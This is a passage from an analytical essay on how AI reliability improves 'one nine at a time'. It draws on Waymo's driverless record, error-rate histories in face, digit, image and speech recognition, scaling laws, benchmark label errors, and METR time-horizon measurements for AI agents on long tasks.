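Thezvi also blames regulation. Washington has held Waymo up, and several other cities need new state laws before driverless cars can operate there. But Arizona imposed few obstacles, and Waymo still took until 2020 to open a public service in Phoenix. The strictest measures have followed failures. California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024. The freeway ban also followed failures. Unreliability therefore causes delay partly through regulation of this kind. Thezvi partly concedes this when he writes that a single incident could derail Waymo's whole programme, which forces the company to be cautious.

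The last candidate raises the question of whether the delay is over. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, such as which lane to take, and Karpathy said that the industry had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them, though he said he did not know how closely Waymo's staff were involved. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some indication of their involvement. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They got through more than 7,000 dead lights in a day, but so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service.

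Remote help is a sensible form of abstention, and it works well as long as cars need it at different times. A power cut makes them all need it at once, so the back-up fails when they need it most. Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they request help less often. To settle Karpathy's doubt, we would need to know how many requests the cars make per mile and how often a wrong answer or no answer would have led to a crash. The safety hub includes neither figure. If every request counted as a failure, Waymo would have several nines fewer than its crash rate suggests, though passengers have little reason to define failure that way.

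### Is the job finished?

When Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near finished, he meant self-driving at scale, when people no longer need a driving licence. By that standard he is plainly right. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, which is about 200 million a year, or 0.006% of what Americans drive. A fleet that doubled its mileage every year would need about 14 years to reach the American total. Waymo hopes to grow faster than that at first, and plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

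Those who think the pessimists have lost use a different standard. Thezvi considers it certain that Waymos are vastly safer than human drivers, and treats the number of cars and the law as the main remaining obstacles. He is largely right about safety when it comes to injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates. Analysts caution that the data come only from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the data also have hardly any snow. Still, Waymo beat human drivers while failing at roadworks, because the crashes it avoids at ordinary intersections far outnumber the ones its odd mistakes have caused so far. This shows that a driverless car can beat human drivers before it can handle every strange situation as a person would, and those who believed otherwise were wrong.

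His second point has held up less well, because he wrote before the freeway ban, when Waymo's move onto freeways seemed permanent. Koopman, who welcomed the ban, told the New York Times that airports are a huge part of Waymo's potential business and that it needs freeways to serve them properly, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*. In late 2026, six years after Waymo began selling trips, reliability still determines which ones it can sell.

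## Error rates in machine learning: steady trends, jumps and counterexamples

The public record of self-driving is too short to show how nines accumulate. Machine learning has longer records because researchers have run the same tests on new systems, in some cases for decades. In several of these records, failure rates fell slowly for years and then dropped sharply when researchers changed their method, which neither the equal-work rule nor the multiplying-work rule predicts.

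### Finding a face among millions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face-recognition software that companies submit. It gives each program a police photograph and has it search a large database for another picture of the same person. The developers never see the pictures. In the simplest version of the test, a search fails if the right person isn't at the top of the program's list of matches.

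Face recognition improved slowly at first. According to NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, the four groups that entered the tests of both 2010 and 2013 cut their errors by between 10% and almost 30%, or at most 0.15 of a nine in three years. Companies then replaced their software with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what to look for in an image. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports an exact repeat of the 2013 test, in which the best program failed on 0.23% of searches, compared with 4.1% for the best program of 2013. The industry made that gain in less than five years, whereas even the fastest-improving of the four groups would have needed about 25 years at its earlier pace.

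Gains have been slower since. On a larger database of 12 million people, the best program of 2018 failed on 0.45% of searches. By March 2025 the lowest failure rate was 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

| Period | People in the database | Failed searches | Nines gained | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | 1.6 million | Down by 10% to 30% | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
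| October 2013 to June 2018 | 1.6 million | 4.1% to 0.23% | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| June 2018 to March 2025 | 12 million | 0.45% to 0.07% | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The last row is the least certain. Grother and colleagues also give a corrected figure of 0.27% for 2018, which would reduce the later gain to 0.6 of a nine. For part of the period, the Japanese company NEC has announced its own results, an error rate of 0.5% (NEC, 2019) and an accuracy of 99.88% (NEC, 2024). Together with its 0.07% error rate in 2025, these imply a gain of about 0.16 of a nine a year, if the three results used the same settings.

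Later results may not be comparable with these. In 2025 NIST suspended testing until September to update its computers and bring in new data (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, 2025). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had placed first in the search of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, a gain of more than 0.2 of a nine. The announcement has no error rates, so its results can't be added to the series.

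Averages hide the fact that recent progress in face recognition has been mainly on hard pictures. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), Brendan Klare of ROC, another supplier, compared programs that judge whether two pictures show the same person. He set the ten best from the previous three years against the ten best older ones. Accuracy had hardly changed on police photographs, which are easy to match. Errors had fallen by a factor of 1.3 on pictures from border kiosks, 1.5 on visa and border pictures, and more than three, or about half a nine, on faces turned over 45 degrees from the camera.

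Software that scores well in the search test can still miss many faces when it works alone. When police investigate a crime, a person looks through the candidates, so the software only needs to put the right face near the top. For unattended use, which NIST's Patrick Grother calls "lights out", the operator sets a minimum similarity score and the program returns only faces that reach it. The 2018 program that failed on 0.45% of searches missed 15.8% when the minimum was set to allow one false alarm in every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. Its reliability fell from 2.3 nines with a person checking its list to 0.8 without one.

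Neural networks also brought a smaller gain in unattended use. On the repeated 2013 test, the best failure rate under that strict setting fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a gain of 0.8 nines rather than 1.25. A buyer who saw only the headline result would have overestimated both how reliable the software was without supervision and how fast it was improving.

### Digits, photographs and telephone calls

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner compared many methods of reading handwritten digits on MNIST, which has a test set of 10,000 images. A simple linear classifier got 12% wrong, while their best single convolutional network got 0.8% wrong, a difference of 1.2 nines. Improvements over the next 22 years added fewer nines than that. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reached an error rate of 0.23% in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for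 Image Classification* (2012), and An, Lee and colleagues reached 0.09% in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020), with networks that voted on each digit.

The best-known jump came in ImageNet, a yearly competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to 16.4% in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network. By 2017 the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25%.

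Karpathy labelled 1,500 of the test's photographs by hand and got 5.1% wrong, which became the usual figure for human performance. Within about a year, programs had a lower error rate than his.

Speech recognition improved at nearly the same time. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that a deep network got 18.5% of words wrong on recorded telephone calls, compared with 27.4% for an established method. Six years later, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues) reported an error rate of 5.1%.

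| Test | Period | Failure rate | Nines gained | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1998 to 2012 | 0.8% to 0.23% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Digits | 2012 to 2020 | 0.23% to 0.09% | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 2010 to 2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | 2011 to 2012 | 25.8% to 16.4% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Photographs | 2012 to 2017 | 16.4% to 2.25% | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Telephone speech | 2011, old method to new | 27.4% to 18.5% | 0.17 | |
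| Telephone speech | 2011 to 2017 | 18.5% to 5.1% | 0.56 | 0.09 |

The speech results somewhat overstate the later gain, because the 2011 figure comes from a fairly simple system and the 2017 figure from several systems combined. The error rate also depends on whether words or sentences are counted. If mistakes fell independently, a system that gets 5.1% of words wrong would make at least one mistake in 41% of ten-word sentences.

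Even the fastest of these series took several years to gain a nine. Karpathy recalled gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, or at least 0.4 nines a year, faster than any rate in either table. The Tesla team may have improved faster because it worked on one product and could choose its own data, or Karpathy may have overestimated its progress.

### What jumps do to the cost rules

A forecast made in 2013 by extending the trend in face recognition would have been far too pessimistic. One made the same way in 2018 would have been too optimistic, because the pace of the previous five years implied a failure rate of about 0.007% by March 2025, and the actual rate was ten times higher. Measuring past progress correctly would not have prevented either error, since the pace depended on how recently the method had changed.

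The equal-work rule cannot explain this sudden fall in the work needed to gain a nine. The multiplying-work rule does no better, because under it the later nine should have taken more work than the earlier one. The claim that engineers must change their method to get further fits the record best, although the old methods were still improving very slowly in 2013.

A defender of either rule could reply that the jump wasn't cheap, because researchers had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s. The face-recognition companies benefited from that work without paying for most of it, and by 2018 at least 28 developers had beaten the best program of 2013. If the total should include all of that research, nobody knows what the jump cost, and the rules become almost impossible to test. A company planning its budget would count only its own part of the work, and by that count the nine was cheap.

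In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading postal codes that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He described this short programming project in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. He kept the original small scale and the same amount of training data, but added techniques that other researchers had developed in the 33 years since. Errors fell by about 60%, or 0.4 of a nine.

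Some of the improvement that seems to come from a new method actually comes from extra data that the method could use. Grother and colleagues note that early neural-network research on faces trained on pictures of around 10,000 people, and that later work used about ten million. If errors fall with the 0.3 power of the amount of data, as they roughly do in some other image tests, a thousandfold increase would add about 0.9 of a nine, most of the 1.25 nines gained by 2018. This is only a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed, because the exponent comes from a different task and a thousand times as many people isn't quite the same as a thousand times as much data.

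Over decades, jumps and slow periods might still average out to roughly equal work per nine. But a team can't plan around that average, because it doesn't know whether the next method will arrive in one year or fifteen.

### The measured curves

Between jumps, it is easier to measure how much more data is needed to lower error. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured this in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) by training networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In every case the error followed a power law over a wide range, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. With very little data the networks did no better than guessing, and the researchers expected the curve to flatten again at some irreducible error.

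For image classification and speech recognition, where mistakes were measured directly, the exponent was about 0.3, so a tenfold cut in errors needs roughly 2,000 times as much data. Even the top of the range, 0.35, implies about 700 times as much. If data is the main expense, each further nine costs far more than ten times the last, the figure some website engineers give.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't seem to make it steeper. With an exponent of 0.3, a design that halves the errors has the same effect as using about ten times as much data, but the next nine still takes another 2,000-fold increase in data. Face recognition followed a similar pattern, with a large gain from a new method and then slower progress after 2018.

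Some of the most famous scaling laws can't be converted into nines because they describe a model's loss, which isn't a failure rate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls with about the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it. If loss were treated as a failure rate, each nine would need an absurd 10²⁰ times as much computing. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people can continue most sentences in many ways.

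Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated this unavoidable part in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the model they built to test it, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. No amount of further scaling could have lowered that by more than 13%. A later re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues put the unavoidable part higher still, which leaves even less room. Language models have nevertheless improved enormously at many tasks since 2022. A tiny fall in average loss can include the few words on which an answer depends, such as the digits of a sum.

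To predict success at a task, researchers need a second step. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers first predicted how much probability the model would assign to correct answers on a science quiz, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that into the share of questions answered correctly. Their forecast for their largest model was only slightly too low. Accuracy can rise very fast in the middle of an S-shaped curve, so a jump in a benchmark score doesn't always mean that the underlying model improved as suddenly.

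Selecting better training data might avoid the power law, under which each further cut in error takes much more data, partly because most new examples add little to what a well-trained network has already learned. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of ranking examples by usefulness and keeping only the best. In a simplified mathematical model, with a good enough ranking, error could fall exponentially with the amount of data kept. Each tenfold cut in error would then take the same number of additional selected examples, as in the equal-work rule. They also saw errors fall faster than a power law in experiments on real image collections.

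An exponential fall in error requires an ever larger pool of data, of which the network trains on an ever smaller share. Somebody still has to collect and rank the whole pool, and the ranking is hard to get right. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, and most worked poorly at that scale. Their own method for unlabelled images could discard about 20% of the pictures with little loss of accuracy, which is useful but far short of an exponential improvement.

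Later work has mostly found large savings rather than a new kind of curve. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that ranking examples by a score can do worse than choosing at random when most of the data is discarded. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best filter depends on the training budget, because a strict filter helps a short run but makes a long run repeat the same good examples until the model learns very little from them.

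The savings can still be large. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues filtered web text with a small classifier and trained a model that performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 3 model on a large set of tests, with 6.6 times less computing. With an exponent of 0.3, a saving of that size would add a quarter of a nine. Language tasks may well have a different exponent, so this is only a rough estimate.

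### When the answer key is wrong

All of these series depend on somebody knowing the right answers. If a share *m* of the labels in a test is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail on about that share of questions. A real system with failure rate *f* will score

$$f_{\text{measured}} \approx m + (1-m)f$$

as long as it rarely makes the same mistake as the answer key. With 5% of labels wrong, a system that really fails 1% of the time appears to fail 6% of the time. If engineers then improve it tenfold, the measured rate drops only to 5.1%. They have gained a full nine, and the test credits them with 0.07.

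In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They found only 15 wrong labels among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set, but the best networks now disagree with only about nine of the labels, so their answers must match some of the wrong ones. The last few tenths of a nine on MNIST are therefore a poor measure of how well a network reads digits.

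The face-recognition tests seem close to the same limit in places. Grother and colleagues found in 2018 that the best programs failed to put the right person among their first 50 candidates about as often as clerks had mislabelled the pictures. Klare asked in 2025 whether the ten best programs were all failing on the same pairs of police photographs, and if so, whether the programs or the labels were wrong. He proposed that NIST examine the remaining errors one by one. He also thought the test might have become too easy, since programs were still improving at the harder task of searching a whole database.

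Besides wrong labels, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, lists very poor pictures, ageing over many years, children and injuries as causes of the remaining errors. He also added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with old and new photographs. Ten current programs could find him from a full-profile picture, but on one of the hardest photographs, none of the ten had him in its first 50 candidates. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population, are another problem. Klare doubts that software working from faces alone will ever tell them apart.

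In speech recognition, people don't always agree on the correct transcript. Microsoft's researchers measured a human error rate of 5.9% on the telephone calls, while IBM's measured 5.1% on the same recordings with more careful transcribers. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched people, but the system didn't reach IBM's figure until 2017. Once a system's errors are as rare as disagreements between careful listeners, the test can't measure another nine of reliability.

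Language-model tests have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked by hand the questions that models seemed to get wrong in 15 popular benchmarks, then corrected or removed the faulty ones. Many apparent failures turned out to be faults in the tests. But leading models still made real mistakes on simple questions, including arithmetic problems for primary-school children. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. For example, several models tended to name the earlier of two events when asked which happened second.

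Noisy labels had therefore made models look less reliable than they were, while also hiding failures that researchers had dismissed as bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2025, so the error rates don't describe today's systems. Newer models may have learned to answer these particular questions, but the method is still useful for checking whether they have.

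Even with clean labels, the size of a test limits how low a failure rate it can confirm. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 1,000 questions rules out only failure rates above 0.3%, or 2.5 nines. Most language-model benchmarks have at most a few thousand questions. That is enough to distinguish a system with one nine from a system with two, but a buyer who needs four nines will need other evidence.

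### From demonstration to wide use

Several technologies of this kind went from a convincing demonstration to wide use without a long gap, so the march of nines does not always take many years.

| System | Demonstration | Wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reading | 1989 | 1996 | 7 years |
| Neural machine translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years |
| Chat assistants | 2020 | 2022 | 2.5 years |
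| Coding assistants | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year |

The start dates here mark the first strong result from the method later used in the product. This choice is partly subjective. Counting from the chatbots of the 1960s, for example, would give chat assistants an interval of more than half a century.

Coding assistants had the shortest gap and the lowest reliability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of short programming problems on its first attempt. GitHub was already previewing Copilot, which used a version of Codex, and put it on general sale in June 2022. In GitHub's own studies, programmers accepted roughly a quarter to a third of its suggestions. The product sold with about 0.15 of a nine because programmers could ignore a bad suggestion in a second or two.

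Chat assistants spread for a similar reason. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the two, its researchers used human ratings to train models to follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this cut the rate of made-up information from 41% to 21% on tasks where the model should have used only the text it received. That is a gain of 0.3 of a nine, and about one in five answers on those tasks still contained made-up information. ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and its answers were useful even though they might be wrong, so its success isn't evidence that the later nines come quickly.

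Machine translation was a mixed case. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* in 2014, and Google began using a neural system for Chinese to English two years later. Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that human raters found 60% fewer errors on average than in Google's previous system. That is a gain of 0.4 of a nine, which is large for a single product update. But millions of people already used Google's translation service despite its mistakes, so the new system only had to beat the old one.

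Banks needed greater reliability from cheque readers, because a wrong amount costs money. They got it by letting the machine reject some cheques, which a clerk then handled. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues wrote that to be worth buying, a machine had to read at least 50% of cheques correctly, with 49% rejected and 1% misread. Their new system did considerably better on 646 business cheques with printed amounts.

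| System | Read correctly | Rejected | Read wrongly | Nines among the cheques it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum worth buying | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.8 |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.9 |

The number of nines hardly changed, but the share of cheques that clerks still had to read fell by almost half. One percent of 646 is only about six cheques, so the exact error rate is uncertain, but the fall in rejections is too large to be due to chance. The machines went into service in 1996 and were soon reading millions of cheques a day. Banks could start using them with fewer than two nines because the machines could reject cheques and leave them to clerks.

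Face recognition was also used early in jobs where a person checked the result. In 2014, when the best program failed on about 4% of searches, governments were already using such software to look for duplicate passport and licence applications. It helped that the failure rate rose by a factor of only about 1.2 when the database became ten times larger.

The best counterexample to slow progress is unlocking a phone by face, because nobody supervises it and a mistake can let in a thief. Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy at comparing faces in 2014, and Apple began selling phones with Face ID in November 2017. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face will unlock the phone at about one in a million, a figure Grother cites in his 2026 talk. That would be six nines of reliability three years after DeepFace's convincing demonstration.

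Apple reached six nines with Face ID by adding an infrared depth camera, which gives the software more information than an ordinary photograph, rather than by improving DeepFace one nine at a time. The owner cooperates by holding the phone at the right distance. Apple could also set a strict threshold, because an owner the phone fails to recognise can enter a passcode. The six nines apply only to strangers, and Apple warns that the risk of a false match is higher with twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The Tesla cars Karpathy worked on had no equivalent of the passcode, and Tesla couldn't control how other people on the road behaved.

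## Long tasks: how small failure rates add up

Unlocking a phone is a single decision, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the agent can't undo a mistake. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 0.6% of the time.

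The same formula has a more encouraging side. The number of steps an agent can take with an overall success rate of *s* is

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{1-p}$$

so each extra nine per step lets the agent take on jobs about ten times as long.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 90% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
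| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on single steps gains less than one percentage point, but it can then manage jobs ten times as long. If the equal-work rule held for single steps, each further block of work would multiply the length of a manageable job by ten.

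### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a job. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

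All but the two smallest models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, still had an error-free total less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

The models became less accurate over successive turns. The growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when the long history was correct, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate.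 Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since after many errors another error is a likely continuation.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it doesn't change the success rate of jobs that a single error ruins. It matters in jobs where the agent could have recovered from the first error, or where two errors are worse than one.

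Self-conditioning also seems to be avoidable. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. For models that don't reason this way, removing old turns from the conversation helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. The million-step Hanoi run was similarly protected because every move was a fresh call to the model.

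Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed at most six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If accuracy was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps (four nines) and Gemini about one in 500 (2.7 nines). These are 2025 models doing simple sums, and real jobs can go wrong in many more ways.

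### How often a person must check

A person can keep a long job on course by checking it at intervals and correcting any errors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates how far apart the checks can be. If each stretch between checks must succeed with probability *R*, its length in steps is

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln R}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

For a 90% chance of getting every step between checks right, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs a check every 10 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right needs a check every 105. A 1,000-step job would therefore need about 100 checks with the first agent and about ten with the second.

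Liang concludes that the frequency of checks "decreases only logarithmically with capability", but this doesn't follow from the formula. If capability means the failure rate per step, cutting failures tenfold cuts the checks about tenfold. If it means the engineering work behind the agent, the conclusion fits even less well, because Liang accepts Karpathy's equal-work rule, under which each equal block of work cuts the checks by another factor of ten.

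The conclusion looks better if capability means the amount of training data. With the exponent of about 0.3 that researchers at Baidu measured for image and speech recognition, ten times as much data would only halve the number of checks. This decline is slow, but still faster than logarithmic. If the decline were logarithmic, an agent with a capability score of 100 would need a score of 10²⁰ to gain one more nine.

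Two of Liang's points still hold despite this objection. With a given agent, a job ten times as long needs ten times as many checks, so people who respond to better agents by giving them longer jobs may check as often as before. Fewer checks may also save little effort, because reviewing 105 steps takes longer than reviewing ten. If the reviewer has to read everything the agent did, the total reading doesn't change.

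### A half-life for agents

Most jobs don't divide neatly into steps, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their length in time. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. MIT Technology Review gives a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

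The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This constant-hazard model is the continuous version of *pⁿ*. If the risk per minute is λ, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

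Setting this equal to one half gives a 50% horizon of $T_{50} = \ln 2 / \lambda$, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. For any other success rate *s*,

$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour should therefore complete 99% of those that take a person about 50 seconds. The table also shows how long each horizon would take to reach the present 50% horizon if all horizons grow at the same pace.

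| Success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

Beyond 90% reliability, each additional nine on a task of fixed length takes about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. The interval is constant because each doubling of the horizon halves the risk of failure per minute, and cutting the risk tenfold takes about 3.3 halvings. The 23-month figure falls within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies, though this may be a coincidence.

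These are equal amounts of calendar time, not of work. AI companies' spending has grown so quickly that a steady pace would be evidence against the rule that each nine takes the same amount of work.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Ord's ratios were close to METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is a quarter as long, whereas Ord's ratio is a third. Across all the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

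Some later models showed a much wider gap. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The constant-hazard model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its successor, Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. For both models, the 50% horizon is about 11 times as long as the 80% horizon. Closing a gap of that size takes about 3.4 doublings, or 14 to 24 months, roughly twice the wait in the table.

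Part of the gap may come from the curve that METR fits to each model's results,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve has to fit tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours. For a strong model, a few failures on very easy tasks make it too flat, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

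METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Changing only the results on the easiest tasks thus shrank the gap between the two horizons from a factor of 11 to about 4. When METR tried several kinds of curve, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, and so the same gap. This suggests that an unusually wide gap for one model is partly noise.

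The 50% horizons are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public reduces the estimate from 12 hours to just over seven.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A wide gap could also mean that agents tend to fail early, so that one that has survived the first part of a task will probably finish it. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

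$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here τ sets the timescale. When κ is 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in February 2026 because of this result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts κ at about 0.6 for most models.

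The table shows what that change would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with constant risk (κ = 1) | Horizon with falling risk (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | less than 1 second |

If progress lengthened the timescale τ and left κ unchanged, which is roughly what Ord sees in Hamilton's results, each nine would still take the same amount of time as the last, but that time would be longer when κ is below 1. At high success rates the failure rate is close to $(t/\tau)^{\kappa}$, so each nine takes 3.3/κ doublings. With κ at 0.6, that is 5.5 doublings, or about 22 months if horizons double every four months and 39 if they double every seven.

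It is unclear whether the Weibull curve is the right one. Hamilton compared it with METR's curve on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. The two curves agree at success rates near the middle but diverge at high ones, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

The people METR timed had an even lower κ, about 0.37. Ord had noticed in 2025 that they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had been constant, they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. But for the same 50% horizon, a lower κ also means worse results on short tasks. At 0.37, the human 80% horizon would be about 21 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so people would have a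 wide gap too.

People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate is an odd standard for judging when agents match them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's trends probably understate progress towards human level for this reason. Its estimate of when agents would reach that level moved from early to late 2026 when they were compared with a stronger group of people, and its author agrees that METR needs better human data.

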